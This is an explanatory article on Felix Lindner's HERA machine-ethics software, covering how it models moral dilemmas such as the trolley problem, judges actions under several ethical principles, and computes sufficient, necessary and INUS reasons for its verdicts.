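# Felix Lindner's work on explaining the moral judgments of machines

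## Felix Lindner, HERA and how the software judges an action

Felix Lindner was a computer scientist who worked on machine ethics, which tries to give artificial agents a way to take moral considerations into account when they act. With colleagues in Freiburg and Denmark, he built a software library called HERA (Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agents). HERA takes a formal description of a situation and an ethical principle written as a logical formula, and computes whether an action is permissible. From 2019 it could also compute reasons for the verdict. Writing ethics down in this way is attractive because people can, in principle, read the basis for the machine's verdicts and dispute it. How far they can do so depends on details, including how HERA represents a situation.

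Lindner was a research associate at the University of Hamburg from 2009 to 2015 and wrote his doctoral thesis there, on considerate behaviour in social robots. From October 2015 to September 2019 he worked in the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence group at the University of Freiburg, and most of the work on HERA dates from those years. In October 2019 he became junior professor for explainable AI at Ulm, and he died on 23 April 2023 after a long illness. According to Ulm University's page *Jun.-Prof. Dr. Felix Lindner✝*, one aim of his research was to ensure that artificial agents do the right thing for the right reasons.

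### A robot with several principles

Lindner developed HERA with Martin Mose Bentzen of the Technical University of Denmark and Bernhard Nebel of Freiburg. The library has Python and Prolog versions, and the University of Edinburgh's *Machine Ethics Hands-On Session* uses it for teaching. The group used Immanuel, a 3D-printed robotic head, for experiments with people. Immanuel can move its eyes, head and jaw and speaks through text-to-speech software.

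Most other systems of the time either labelled particular actions as forbidden or searched for the option with the best total outcome. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (2017), argued that a robot should have several ethical principles instead, and gave three reasons. An action that passes several principles might be acceptable to more people. When the principles disagree, the robot can signal uncertainty, hesitate and ask a human what is right. Designers can also model different robot personalities by giving robots different moral views.

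The paper presents the wider acceptance as a conjecture. There is some evidence that people do not divide neatly by moral principle. In *Discussions About Lying With An Ethical Reasoning Robot*, Lindner, Wächter and Bentzen (2017) had participants debate with Immanuel whether a particular lie was permissible. Some participants leaned towards utilitarian judgments, which are based on the total good an action produces, and others towards deontological ones, which are based on the act itself. Both groups gave arguments for and against lying.

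People may blame a robot more if it hesitates. In *Perception of an Uncertain Ethical Reasoning Robot* (2018), Stellmach and Lindner showed 80 people a video in which the robot Immanuel said it would push a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley from killing five others. In one version Immanuel spoke firmly; in the other it paused, said "hm" and looked about. Across the whole sample, the difference in blame narrowly missed statistical significance. Among the 53 people who had never heard of trolley problems, those who saw the hesitant robot blamed it more, with a median of 5 against 3.5 on a five-point scale. Stellmach and Lindner looked at this smaller group only after the full sample had failed to support their hypothesis, so the result is suggestive at best.

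### Describing a situation

Before HERA can judge an action, somebody has to translate the situation into a causal agency model. The group adapted this format from the causal models of Judea Pearl and Joseph Halpern so that it would also cover intentions and moral value. Lindner and Möllney's *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles* (2019) uses the symmetric trolley problem as an example. A runaway trolley is about to kill one person, and a bystander can pull a lever to divert it onto a second track, where it will kill another person instead.

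A causal agency model M has six parts, written (A, C, F, I, u, W). The sign ¬ means "not", so ¬d₁ means that person 1 survives.

| Part | What it contains | In the symmetric trolley problem |
|---|---|---|
| A | The actions | a₁: pull the lever; a₂: refrain |
| C | The consequences | d₁: person 1 dies; d₂: person 2 dies |
| F | One equation per consequence, fixing when it is true | d₁ := ¬a₁; d₂ := a₁ |
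| I | What the agent intends by each action | For a₁: a₁ and ¬d₁; for a₂: a₂ only |
| u | A whole number for how good or bad each item is | Both actions 0; each death −1; each survival +1 |
| W | The options open to the agent | a₁ true and a₂ false; or a₁ false and a₂ true |

Once the agent picks an option from W, the equations in F determine everything else. If the bystander pulls, a₁ is true, so d₂ is true and d₁ is false. In longer causal chains, the software first works out the consequences that depend only on actions, then the ones that depend on those, and so on. This process always ends because the equations are not allowed to be circular. HERA judges situations, where a situation is a model M together with one performed action α, written ⟨M, wα⟩.

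The intentions in I follow a few rules. An agent always intends the action it performs, cannot intend both a thing and its negation, and can intend a consequence only if the action has some causal influence on it. The bystander who pulls the lever intends to pull it and intends person 1 to survive, but only foresees the death of person 2.

Whoever writes the model chooses the numbers in u, and some of them are open to argument. In *Perceived Difficulty of Moral Dilemmas Depends on Their Causal Structure*, Kuhnert, Lindner and colleagues (2017) considered giving survival a value of 0, since a person who survives is no better off than before. They chose a positive value because escaping danger intuitively seems good, and said their findings did not depend on the choice. The choice also doesn't affect the verdicts of the two simplest principles below, which depend only on whether a value is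 negative.

### Refraining, and what counts as causing

Refraining has its own variable, a₂, but it appears in no equation in F. In the model, person 1 dies if the lever is not pulled (¬a₁), which is a different statement from "the bystander refrains" (a₂). Refraining has a separate variable partly because, with three or more options, "not a₁" no longer means doing nothing. Lindner and his colleagues also wanted to distinguish causing harm from letting it happen, and an action that appears in no equation can let harm happen but cannot cause it.

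HERA uses the but-for test from law to identify causes, so one thing causes another if the second would not have occurred without the first. Causes(p, q) is true in a situation if p and q both hold there, and q becomes false when p is forced to be false and the rest is recomputed from the equations.

Take pulling the lever. In that situation a₁ and d₂ are both true. Force a₁ to be false, and the equation d₂ := a₁ makes d₂ false as well. Person 2 would have lived but for the pull, so pulling causes the death. (By the same test it also causes the survival of person 1.)

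When the agent refrains, a₂ and d₁ are both true. If a₂ is forced to be false, d₁ stays true, because its equation depends only on a₁, which is still false. Person 1 dies anyway, so refraining does not cause the death.

The result arises because switching off "refrain" in the test does not switch on "pull". The test instead compares refraining with a state in which the bystander neither pulls nor refrains, which is not among the options in W. Had it compared refraining with pulling, person 1 would have survived and refraining would have counted as the cause. Lindner and Möllney defend the asymmetry by saying that the agent can avoid the harm by doing less only in the case of pulling. Many people share that intuition, though many consequentialists reject it. Here the modeller builds it into the equations before the software applies any ethical principle.

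A modeller can also break this convention, because the definition of a causal agency model does not rule that out. Katrin Möllney, Lindner's co-author on the 2019 paper, had written her bachelor's thesis, *Berechnung von Gründen unter verschiedenen ethischen Prinzipien* ("Computing reasons under various ethical principles", 2019), under his supervision at Freiburg. It models a hijacked airliner that terrorists mean to fly into a building. The government can shoot it down or refrain, and the passengers die either way, so the equation for their deaths is "shoot or refrain". If the government refrains, "shoot" is already false, and forcing "refrain" to false as well means the passengers live. Refraining therefore causes their deaths under the but-for test, and a principle against causing harm would forbid the government to do nothing.

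### Three principles and their verdicts

An ethical principle in HERA is a formula, and an action is permissible if the formula is true in the situation. The 2019 version of the language can express that an item is good, bad or neutral, that the agent intends it, and that one item causes another. The usual connectives (not, and, or, if–then) join these expressions. Checking whether a formula holds in a given model is a standard technique in computer science called model checking.

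The deontological principle looks only at the action itself:

> ¬Bad(α)

The do-no-harm principle looks only at what the action causes:

> Bad(c) → ¬Causes(α, c), for every consequence c and its negation

The action must not have caused anything bad, though the situation may contain harm that the action did not cause.

Applied to the symmetric trolley problem, the two principles give four verdicts.

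- **Pulling, deontological principle.** The value of a₁ is 0, so pulling is not bad, and it is permissible.
- **Refraining, deontological principle.** The value of a₂ is also 0, and refraining is permissible too.
- **Pulling, do-no-harm principle.** The death of person 2 is bad and pulling causes it. The formula is false and pulling is impermissible.
- **Refraining, do-no-harm principle.** The death of person 1 is bad, but refraining causes nothing. Refraining is permissible.

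Anyone who checks these against the preprint of the 2019 paper will find a misprint. The preprint defines Bad(p) as 0 < u(p), which is also its condition for Good(p). The definition should be u(p) < 0, since the deaths in the example have the value −1 and the text treats them as bad, and Möllney's thesis states the deontological principle as u(a) ≥ 0. All four verdicts are the same under the misprinted definition, so the mistake would show only in the reasons given for them. Read literally, the do-no-harm principle would forbid pulling the lever because doing so saves person 1.

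The deontological verdict on pulling may also surprise readers, because many textbooks hold that deontology forbids pulling the lever. Lindner and Möllney acknowledge this and reply that giving the action of pulling a negative value reproduces the textbook answer. They consider this justified if one regards pulling the lever and causing the death as the same act. They conclude that a moral judgment depends on how one understands the situation as well as on the principle. This concession is larger than it looks, because two people who agree entirely on the deontological principle can still reach opposite verdicts if only one of them gives pulling a negative value in the model.

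The principle of double effect is more demanding. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives, it is sometimes permissible to cause harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good, even where it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that good. HERA breaks this down into five conditions, all of which an action must meet:

1. The action itself is good or neutral.
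2. The agent intends no bad consequence.
3. The agent intends at least one good consequence.
4. No bad consequence is a means to a good one, that is, a but-for cause of it.
5. The values of the consequences that the action causes add up to more than zero.

The first condition is the same as the deontological principle. In the symmetric trolley problem, pulling the lever meets the first four conditions but fails the fifth, because the values of one life saved and one lost add up to 0. If there are five people on the main track instead of one, with values of −5 for their deaths and +5 for their survival, the total becomes 4 and pulling the lever is permissible.

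The HERA publications give different answers on whether the principle of double effect permits refraining in the five-person case. The table of results in the 2017 paper by Lindner and colleagues marks the principle as not applicable, because refraining has no direct consequences to assess, while the accompanying text calls refraining permissible. Möllney checked the five conditions one by one and found refraining impermissible, because it fails the third and the fifth. She is right on the definition as written, since an agent who refrains intends nothing except to refrain, so there is no intended good and the third condition is false. One may well think this a bad result and a sign that the principle should be amended, but the definition is explicit enough for a student to show by hand that it yields neither of the answers published in 2017.

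### Verdicts without reasons

Immanuel could already give explanations of a sort in 2017. Along with each judgment, HERA recorded which conditions of the principle the action met and which it violated. The robot picked sentence patterns and movements from the group's database according to the principle and the judgment. If a lie failed the fourth condition of double effect, the robot could reply that lying was not allowed because it would involve using a bad means.

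This works tolerably when a principle has several conditions and somebody has written a suitable phrase for each. It works less well for the do-no-harm principle, which has only one condition. A person told that an action violated it learns only that the action caused some harm, but needs to know which harm in order to object. Outside the robot's repertoire of phrases, users got even less explanation. In early 2019, according to Möllney, HERA returned only "True" or "False".

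At the other extreme, one could recite the whole formula. For refraining in the symmetric trolley problem, which has only two people and one lever, the formula consists of four if–then statements containing eight separate claims about what is bad and what causes what. It grows with every consequence the modeller adds, and most of the claims are irrelevant to any particular verdict. The paper that Lindner and Möllney presented at the German AI conference in Kassel in September 2019 gives a general procedure for finding the relevant ones. The procedure operates on the same formula that produced the judgment, so nobody has to write an explanation for each principle by hand.

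## Computing the reasons behind a judgment

In the thesis she submitted in February 2019, Möllney first wrote the reasons by hand. For each of HERA's principles, she worked out what would explain a permission and what would explain a prohibition. Each explanation consisted of the model, the action, the verdict, a reason written as a formula, and a label marking the reason as sufficient, necessary or both.

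The thesis explains the labels with a forest fire, an example from Halpern. If the fire starts only when lightning strikes and somebody also drops a match, the lightning is necessary, since there would be no fire without it, but it is not sufficient. If either one alone would start the fire, the lightning is sufficient but not necessary, because the match would have started it anyway. Permission under the do-no-harm principle resembles the fire that needs both, because every consequence has to pass the test. Prohibition resembles the fire that needs only one, because a single harm caused by the action is enough to prohibit it.

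### From hand-written reasons to the formula

Writing reasons by hand works well for short principles. Under the deontological principle, the value of the action is the whole explanation. Under double effect, explaining a permission requires citing all five conditions, while one violated condition is enough to explain a prohibition. It is harder for HERA's Pareto principle, which forbids an action if another option is better in some respect and worse in none. In the hijacked airliner case, Möllney's reason for forbidding the government to refrain consists of eleven if–then statements.

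Her main objection was that anyone who added a principle to HERA would also have to analyse its reasons and write a second definition. This also risks error, since nothing guarantees that the explanation matches the principle. In the thesis, for example, Möllney wrote two definitions of the reasons for violating the fourth condition of double effect, because HERA also uses that condition as a principle in its own right. One joins the offending harms with "or" and the other with "and", so they differ when there is more than one such harm.

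Every principle was already in HERA as a logical formula, so she extracted the reasons from the formulas. One can rewrite any such formula in disjunctive normal form, a list of alternatives joined by "or". Each alternative is a conjunction of literals (basic statements or their negations), and if one alternative is true, so is the whole formula. Her program returns as sufficient reasons the alternatives that are true in the situation. If the action is forbidden, the formula is false, so the program first negates it to get a true one. To find necessary reasons, a helper program searches the true alternatives for the smallest sets of literals whose reversal would make the formula false.

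The reasons were correct but hard to follow. In the airliner case, the program gave nine sufficient reasons why double effect forbids refraining and sixteen necessary reasons why the Pareto principle permits shooting. The conversion also separates statements that belong together. A user might learn that pulling the lever is forbidden because a death is bad, without learning that pulling it causes the death.

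Möllney therefore tried a variant with abstraction. A single placeholder replaces each group of statements that belong together before the conversion, and the program restores the original statements at the end. This cut the nine reasons to two and the sixteen to one. The modeller has to mark the groups for every principle, which brings back some of the manual work, though Möllney thought it was less than writing reasons by hand. The variant can also produce a reason that amounts to restating the whole principle. For refraining under the do-no-harm principle, the sufficient reason now contains every if–then statement in the formula. Möllney counted this as a strength because the reason covers all the consequences.

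### The published algorithm

The algorithm that Lindner and Möllney published later in 2019 works without the abstraction and looks for prime implicants instead of using a normal form. A prime implicant is a conjunction of literals that guarantees a formula is true, but would not if any literal were removed. This is a sounder basis, because a normal form can list alternatives that are longer than necessary and can miss others. For example, "(x and y) or (not x and z)" is in normal form, but it doesn't list "y and z", which also guarantees that the formula is true.

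For a permissible action, the procedure has five steps:

1. HERA writes the principle out for the situation, with one if–then statement per consequence.
2. A SAT solver, which is a program that searches for ways to make a formula true, lists every combination of truth values that does so.
3. A filter removes combinations that no situation could have, such as one in which the same item is both good and bad.
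4. HERA cuts each remaining combination down to the smallest parts that still guarantee the formula. These are the prime implicants.
5. HERA keeps the prime implicants that are true in the actual situation, and these are the sufficient reasons.

### Refraining from pulling the lever

When the bystander in the symmetric trolley problem refrains, person 1 dies and person 2 survives, so d₁ and ¬d₂ hold. The do-no-harm formula for this situation is:

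> (Bad(d₁) → ¬Causes(a₂, d₁)) ∧ (Bad(¬d₂) → ¬Causes(a₂, ¬d₂))

The paper includes two more statements, about ¬d₁ and d₂, but its results do not use them. They do not affect the verdict, because an action cannot cause something that does not happen.

Each if–then statement holds if either the outcome is not bad or refraining does not cause it. The formula contains four basic claims, which have 16 possible combinations of truth values, and nine of these make the formula true. The filter keeps all nine, which reduce to four prime implicants.

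| Prime implicant | In words | True here? |
|---|---|---|
| ¬Causes(a₂, d₁) ∧ ¬Causes(a₂, ¬d₂) | Refraining causes neither the death of person 1 nor the survival of person 2 | Yes |
| ¬Causes(a₂, d₁) ∧ ¬Bad(¬d₂) | Refraining does not cause the death of person 1, and the survival of person 2 is not bad | Yes |
| ¬Bad(d₁) ∧ ¬Causes(a₂, ¬d₂) | The death of person 1 is not bad, and refraining does not cause the survival of person 2 | No |
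| ¬Bad(d₁) ∧ ¬Bad(¬d₂) | Neither outcome is bad | No |

The last two fail because the death of person 1 is bad, which leaves two sufficient reasons. In the paper's preprint, both of these rows contain the misprint Bad(¬d₁), which should be Bad(d₁) in the third row and Bad(¬d₂) in the fourth. The prose beside the formulas describes the correct versions, and Möllney's thesis has the corresponding terms right for the five-person trolley.

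Necessary reasons come from prime implicates. A prime implicate is a smallest disjunction of literals that must be true whenever the formula is true. To find them, HERA negates the formula, computes the prime implicants of the result, and negates each of those. The negated formula describes the two ways in which refraining could have been forbidden:

> (Bad(d₁) ∧ Causes(a₂, d₁)) ∨ (Bad(¬d₂) ∧ Causes(a₂, ¬d₂))

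Each bracket is a prime implicant of this formula. Negating the brackets gives the prime implicates of the original:

> ¬Bad(d₁) ∨ ¬Causes(a₂, d₁)
>
> ¬Bad(¬d₂) ∨ ¬Causes(a₂, ¬d₂)

HERA then drops the parts that are false in the situation. In the upper line, ¬Bad(d₁) is false, so only ¬Causes(a₂, d₁) remains. Both parts of the lower line are true, so both remain. It was therefore necessary that refraining did not cause the death of person 1, and also that the survival of person 2 was either not bad or not caused by refraining.

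Lindner and Möllney drop the false parts because it would be strange to tell someone that refraining would have been forbidden if the death had been bad and refraining had caused it, when the death is already bad. But dropping them changes what "necessary" means. The full prime implicate holds in every situation that satisfies the formula, while the shortened one is necessary only if the badness of the death stays fixed. If the death were neutral, refraining could cause it and still be permissible.

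### Pulling the lever

When the bystander pulls, ¬d₁ and d₂ hold and the do-no-harm formula is false. HERA negates it and looks for reasons why the negation is true:

> (Bad(¬d₁) ∧ Causes(a₁, ¬d₁)) ∨ (Bad(d₂) ∧ Causes(a₁, d₂))

The two brackets are again the prime implicants. Pulling causes the survival of person 1, but survival is not bad, so the left bracket is false. The right bracket is true, so the only sufficient reason is that the death of person 2 is bad and pulling causes it.

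The necessary reasons need more care than the paper gives them. A prime implicate of this formula takes one claim from each bracket, so there are four:

> Bad(¬d₁) ∨ Bad(d₂)
>
> Bad(¬d₁) ∨ Causes(a₁, d₂)
>
> Causes(a₁, ¬d₁) ∨ Bad(d₂)
>
> Causes(a₁, ¬d₁) ∨ Causes(a₁, d₂)

Since Bad(¬d₁) is false, the upper two reduce to Bad(d₂) and Causes(a₁, d₂), which are the necessary reasons that Lindner and Möllney report. But Causes(a₁, ¬d₁) is true, so the lower two stay as they are. They are redundant, because each only adds an alternative to one of the short reasons. An implementation therefore has to check again for the smallest reasons after dropping the false parts. In her thesis, Möllney calls for such a check in her earlier program, but the published description does not mention one.

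In both cases, the most basic reasons are claims about what is bad and what causes what. The algorithm treats Causes(a₂, d₁) as a basic claim, even though HERA computes its truth from the model's equations. Someone told that refraining does not cause the death of person 1 will not learn that this depends on leaving "refrain" out of the equations. They would have to read the model to dispute that convention.

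### What the computation costs

The work grows quickly with the number of consequences, which is hard to see in an example as small as the trolley problem. Suppose n consequences hold in a situation. The do-no-harm formula then has n if–then statements, each of which can hold in two ways independently of the others. This gives 2ⁿ prime implicants but only n prime implicates, one per statement. The SAT solver has to list 3ⁿ combinations, because each statement is true in three of the four combinations of truth values for its two claims. Lindner and Möllney do not give these counts, but the counts follow from the form of the principle.

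| Consequences that hold (n) | Combinations to list (3ⁿ) | Prime implicants (2ⁿ) | Prime implicates (n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 1,024 | 10 |
| 20 | 3,486,784,401 | 1,048,576 | 20 |

For a forbidden action, where HERA starts from the negated formula, the last two columns change places.

Keeping only the true prime implicants may still leave many. If an action causes none of 20 consequences and ten of them are bad, then 1,024 prime implicants are true, and each is a sufficient reason for the same verdict.

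HERA explained refraining very quickly under the do-no-harm principle, but under double effect it took several minutes on an ordinary desktop computer in 2019. Möllney had timed her earlier program on the airliner case, which has only three consequences. Under double effect, the program took 4 minutes and 39 seconds just to build the normal form. She concluded that the method was too slow for a self-driving car that needs a person's approval within seconds, though a system with more time could compute its reasons and store them for later.

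Lindner and Möllney blamed the delay on two things: finding even one prime implicant is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm is fast in every case, and HERA lists every prime implicant. They proposed using better enumeration algorithms from the literature and exploiting the simple form of some principles. The do-no-harm principle, for instance, needs only statements with two literals each, and a computer can quickly decide whether a formula of this kind is satisfiable. This would speed up the individual steps but would not reduce the number of prime implicants, which is 2ⁿ for the do-no-harm formula despite its simple form.

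### The same method for classifiers

Lindner and Möllney compare an ethical principle to a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. Here the inputs are situations and the categories are "permissible" and "impermissible". The comparison connects their work to *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018), which defines a prime-implicant explanation as a minimal part of the input that fixes the decision whatever the rest of the input is.

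Its example is a classifier for university admissions with four yes-or-no features: work experience, being a first-time applicant, passing the entrance exam and having good grades. An applicant with all four is admitted, and there are three explanations:

- experience and grades
- experience, first application and exam
- first application, exam and grades

These are sufficient reasons in HERA's sense. HERA starts with the formula, but nobody has written down the classifier's rule, so Shih and colleagues first have to convert a Bayesian network, a probabilistic model, into a decision diagram.

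Möllney also likened her necessary reasons to that paper's other kind of explanation, the minimum-cardinality explanation, but the two do not match. A minimum-cardinality explanation consists of the fewest positive features that would preserve the decision. For the applicant above, these are experience and grades. Neither is necessary, since the classifier would still admit the applicant if either one were missing.

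There is a closer match in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022). That paper uses the "complete reason" for a decision, which is equivalent to all the sufficient reasons joined by "or". Its prime implicates are the necessary reasons, and they contain only facts that are true of the input, so there are no false parts to drop. For refraining, the complete reason is:

> ¬Causes(a₂, d₁) ∧ (¬Causes(a₂, ¬d₂) ∨ ¬Bad(¬d₂))

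Its two parts are exactly HERA's two necessary reasons. For pulling, the same method gives Bad(d₂) and Causes(a₁, d₂) without the redundant extras.

By 2026 researchers were applying this kind of explanation, now often called an "abductive explanation", to much larger systems. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) covers gradient-boosted trees, which combine many decision trees, and also explains how confident the model is. In *ExplAIner* (2026), users request various types of explanation in a query language, and a SAT solver finds the answers. However, computing explanations is NP-hard for collections of trees, though feasible for single decision trees, according to the survey *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026). *On the Complexity of Enumerating Prime Implicants from Decision-DNNF Circuits* (2023) gives evidence that listing every sufficient reason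 is difficult even for single trees.

One way around this is to ignore prime implicants that are false of the input, as Shih and colleagues already did in 2018. On four data sets, their shortcut was about 1.4 to 2.6 times as fast as computing all the prime implicants first, and its diagrams were about 4 to 15 times smaller.

Another way is to compute a single reason. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) describes a procedure for neural networks that starts with the whole input and removes attributes one at a time, leaving only those that guarantee the output. The same procedure would suit HERA. With 20 consequences, the do-no-harm principle involves 40 facts about the situation, so 40 checks would yield a sufficient reason, compared with 3.5 billion combinations for the published algorithm. However, the order of removal determines which reason the procedure finds. For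 refraining, trying to remove "the survival of person 2 is not bad" before "refraining does not cause that survival" gives the first row of the table of prime implicants, and the opposite order gives the second.

HERA's filter for impossible combinations also has a counterpart in this literature. Möllney's program once gave a reason that included both that a building's survival had a value above 0 and that this value was at least 0. The published filter would not necessarily prevent such repetition. It removes impossible combinations, but the test for the smallest parts, as the paper describes it, ignores the fact that whatever is good cannot be bad. Gorji and Rubin, in *Sufficient Reasons for Classifier Decisions in the Presence of Domain Constraints*, developed a more general theory of reasons for cases where some combinations of features cannot occur. Liem and Dubslaff (2026), in *Implicit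 Computation of Filtered Prime Implicants*, note that programs that compute all prime implicants and then filter them have handled only small cases. Their own software filters a compressed representation instead, though they have not yet measured how much this helps.

A sufficient reason always exists when every input has the same fixed set of variables, as in HERA once the model is complete. Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations*, showed that one may not exist for graphs and strings, where one input can contain another. For example, the text "great" is positive but "not great" is negative, so the presence of "great" does not guarantee a positive classification. They found conflicts of this type in nine of the ten data sets they examined. HERA faces a similar difficulty if the modeller extends a model. If the modeller added a harm that the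 action causes, the do-no-harm principle would prohibit an action it had previously permitted, even though every fact in the old sufficient reason would still be true.

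## Choosing which reason to state and testing whether people understand it

Under the do-no-harm principle, HERA finds two sufficient and two necessary reasons for refraining in the symmetric trolley problem. All four are correct, but listening to a robot state them all would be tedious, so Lindner and Möllney considered what each kind of reason is useful for.

Sufficient reasons show how the robot's rule applies to a case. Someone who hears that refraining is permissible because it causes neither the death of person 1 nor the survival of person 2 can infer that the robot permits whatever causes nothing. Necessary reasons identify what would have to change for the judgment to be different. If refraining had caused the death of person 1, the principle would have forbidden it. Lindner and Möllney suggest that an agent could learn from necessary reasons how to act in future.

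Sufficient and necessary reasons also differ in length. A sufficient reason for a permission under the do-no-harm principle must cover every consequence, so with 20 consequences it contains 20 claims. A necessary reason covers only one consequence, but it may be one that nobody was worried about, such as the survival of person 2.

### INUS reasons

Lindner and Möllney turned to the philosophy of causation to find a short, relevant reason to state. In 1965 J. L. Mackie proposed that what people call a cause is usually an *insufficient* but *necessary* part of a condition that is itself *unnecessary* but *sufficient*, or INUS for short. His example was a short circuit that sets a house on fire. The short circuit is not enough by itself, since there must also be something flammable nearby and no working sprinkler. Together these conditions are enough to start the fire, but without the short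 circuit the others would not be. The combination is not necessary, because houses also burn down for other reasons.

The claim that refraining does not cause the death of person 1 fits this pattern. It is insufficient because it leaves out person 2. It is part of both sufficient reasons, and neither of those is necessary because the other would be enough. The robot can therefore say that refraining is permissible because it does not cause the death of person 1, without mentioning person 2.

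HERA finds such reasons by checking, for each necessary reason, whether some sufficient reason contains all of its literals. The other necessary reason for refraining is that the survival of person 2 is either not bad or not caused by refraining. It fails the test because no sufficient reason contains both literals.

Mackie's condition gives no result for the deontological principle, because the only relevant fact, that the action is not bad, is sufficient on its own. Lindner and Möllney therefore dropped the requirements that the part be insufficient and the whole unnecessary. Any necessary reason that is part of a sufficient reason now qualifies, and the robot can say, "Refraining is permissible (according to deontology), because refraining is not morally bad."

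Under the do-no-harm principle, the judgment about pulling the lever has two INUS reasons: the death of person 2 is bad, and pulling the lever causes it. Either reason sounds natural when stated alone, but the listener has to infer the other.

HERA's version is weaker than Mackie's in those two respects but stricter in a third. For Mackie, a part of a condition is "necessary" if the rest would not suffice on its own. By that standard, "the survival of person 2 is not bad" would also count, because one of the sufficient reasons for refraining would not be sufficient without it. HERA requires the part to be necessary for the verdict. This is closer to Mackie's further test for whether a condition caused something on a particular occasion, which requires that no sufficient condition lacking it was present. HERA's stricter requirement makes the list short and sometimes empty.

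### When either of two harms would be enough

Suppose that pulling the lever kills both people. The do-no-harm principle forbids it, and either death would be enough for the prohibition. This is a case of overdetermination, like the forest fire that either the lightning or the match would have started. There are two sufficient reasons:

> Bad(d₁) ∧ Causes(a₁, d₁)
>
> Bad(d₂) ∧ Causes(a₁, d₂)

To make pulling permissible, one would have to deal with both deaths, and for each death either its badness or its cause could change. This gives four necessary reasons:

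> Bad(d₁) ∨ Bad(d₂)
>
> Bad(d₁) ∨ Causes(a₁, d₂)
>
> Causes(a₁, d₁) ∨ Bad(d₂)
>
> Causes(a₁, d₁) ∨ Causes(a₁, d₂)

Every necessary reason mentions both deaths, while every sufficient reason mentions only one. No necessary reason is therefore part of a sufficient one, so there is no INUS reason. Lindner and Möllney conclude that any software that turns reasons into sentences must also be able to use necessary and sufficient reasons.

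This gap is awkward, because killing two people should be no harder to explain than killing one. It appears under this principle whenever an action causes two or more harms that each have their own variable. If pulling killed five people with one variable each, there would be five sufficient reasons, 32 necessary reasons and no INUS reason. But Möllney's model of the ordinary trolley problem uses a single variable for all five deaths, which brings back the short reason. Whether the robot has a short answer therefore depends on how many variables the modeller uses for the harm.

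### What the listener knows and what a friend would say

A listener who lacks the background may not understand even a short reason. Lindner and Möllney imagine somebody who hears that pulling the lever causes the death of person 2 and asks why that makes it impermissible. The listener may not know the do-no-harm principle, or may not know that the model counts this death as bad. HERA gives the same reasons regardless of what the listener knows, and Lindner and Möllney left open whether extra information or a dialogue would solve the problem.

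Möllney had already found a harder case in her thesis. Her program gave "the passengers die" as a necessary reason why the Pareto principle forbids the government to refrain from shooting down the hijacked airliner. This is correct, because if refraining spared the passengers, shooting would be worse than refraining in one respect, and the principle would no longer forbid refraining. But hardly anyone could work this out without knowing the principle. Möllney thought users should not have to study the model and the principle before asking for an explanation.

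A different objection comes from the philosopher Michael Stocker, who in 1976 described a visit to a friend in hospital. Lindner and Möllney apply the example to their own system. A robot following the deontological principle would say "I visit you, because visiting is not bad", and one following the do-no-harm principle would say that the visit causes no harm. Both statements may be true, but the friend would want to hear that the visitor cares.

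More detail would not help here, because the 2019 version of HERA's language can express that something is good, bad, intended or caused, but not that someone cares for a particular person. According to *Felix Lindner Publications*, Lindner and Bentzen had formalised Kant's rule against treating people merely as means in 2018, which brings the people affected by an action into the model. A reason based on that rule could at least mention the friend, but telling them "I am treating you as an end" at their bedside would not be much better.

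There is some indirect evidence that people want a robot to do more than apply a principle. In *Perception of Creative Responses to Moral Dilemmas by a Conversational Robot*, Lindner, Kuhnert and colleagues assigned each of 200 people to one of three dilemmas and showed them four videos of Immanuel responding to it. One response was utilitarian, one was deontological, a fatalistic one held that no option was right, and a creative one looked for a way out that the dilemma did not offer. In one dilemma, a robot considers telling a sick man that it will lose its job unless he exercises. The paper's model of a creative solution adds the option of reminding him how great life is with his grandchildren.

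| Dilemma | Preferred the creative response | Preferred the deontological response | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying to a sick man so that he exercises | 57 | 9 | 73 |
| Diverting a runaway train in a coal mine | 39 | 4 | 64 |
| Showing a child a film that the parent has forbidden | 19 | 31 | 63 |

The responses differed in both what they proposed and how they justified it, so people may simply have preferred a plan that involved no lying and no deaths. Lindner and colleagues also had to model the creative alternatives by hand.

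### Explaining plans

The bystander at the lever performs a single action, but robots usually carry out plans, sequences of actions that lead from a starting state to a goal. Lindner, Robert Mattmüller and Nebel had already extended HERA's judgments to plans. In *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022) extended the reasons for those judgments to plans as well.

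They changed the definition of causing so that a plan causes a fact if the fact holds at the end and some action in the plan has that fact as an effect. This drops the but-for test, so a plan that includes smashing an already broken window counts as causing the window to be broken.

Their example of a forbidden plan has one good action, a₁, and two bad ones, a₂ and a₃. The deontological principle forbids any plan that contains a bad action, so Bad(a₂) and Bad(a₃) are each a sufficient reason. To find the necessary reason, the software computes a minimal hitting set, which is a smallest set that contains at least one element of every sufficient reason. Here that set is {Bad(a₂), Bad(a₃)}, so the system can report that the plan is bad because a₂ and a₃ are bad.

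In the 2019 paper, the same necessary reason would have been a disjunction, "a₂ is bad or a₃ is bad". Changing "or" to "and" improves the sentence, since "or" suggests that the robot doesn't know which action is bad. Strictly, though, the "and" statement is not necessary for the verdict. If a₂ became harmless, the statement would be false, but the plan would still be forbidden because of a₃. The statement is better understood as a list of everything that has to change for the plan to be permitted.

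A forbidden plan always has at least one such list, even when it has no INUS reason, but it may have several. In the case where pulling kills both people, each of the four necessary reasons corresponds to a hitting set. One of them would produce the sentence "pulling is impermissible because the death of person 1 is bad and pulling causes the death of person 2", which would puzzle most listeners. The example in the 2022 paper avoids this problem because each of its sufficient reasons contains only one claim.

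### Asking "why A rather than B?"

A necessary reason involves a contrast between the actual situation and one in which the verdict would have been different. But people who ask for an explanation often want to know why the robot chose one course of action over another. An answer to that question is called a contrastive explanation, and the planner has to construct the alternative before the two can be compared.

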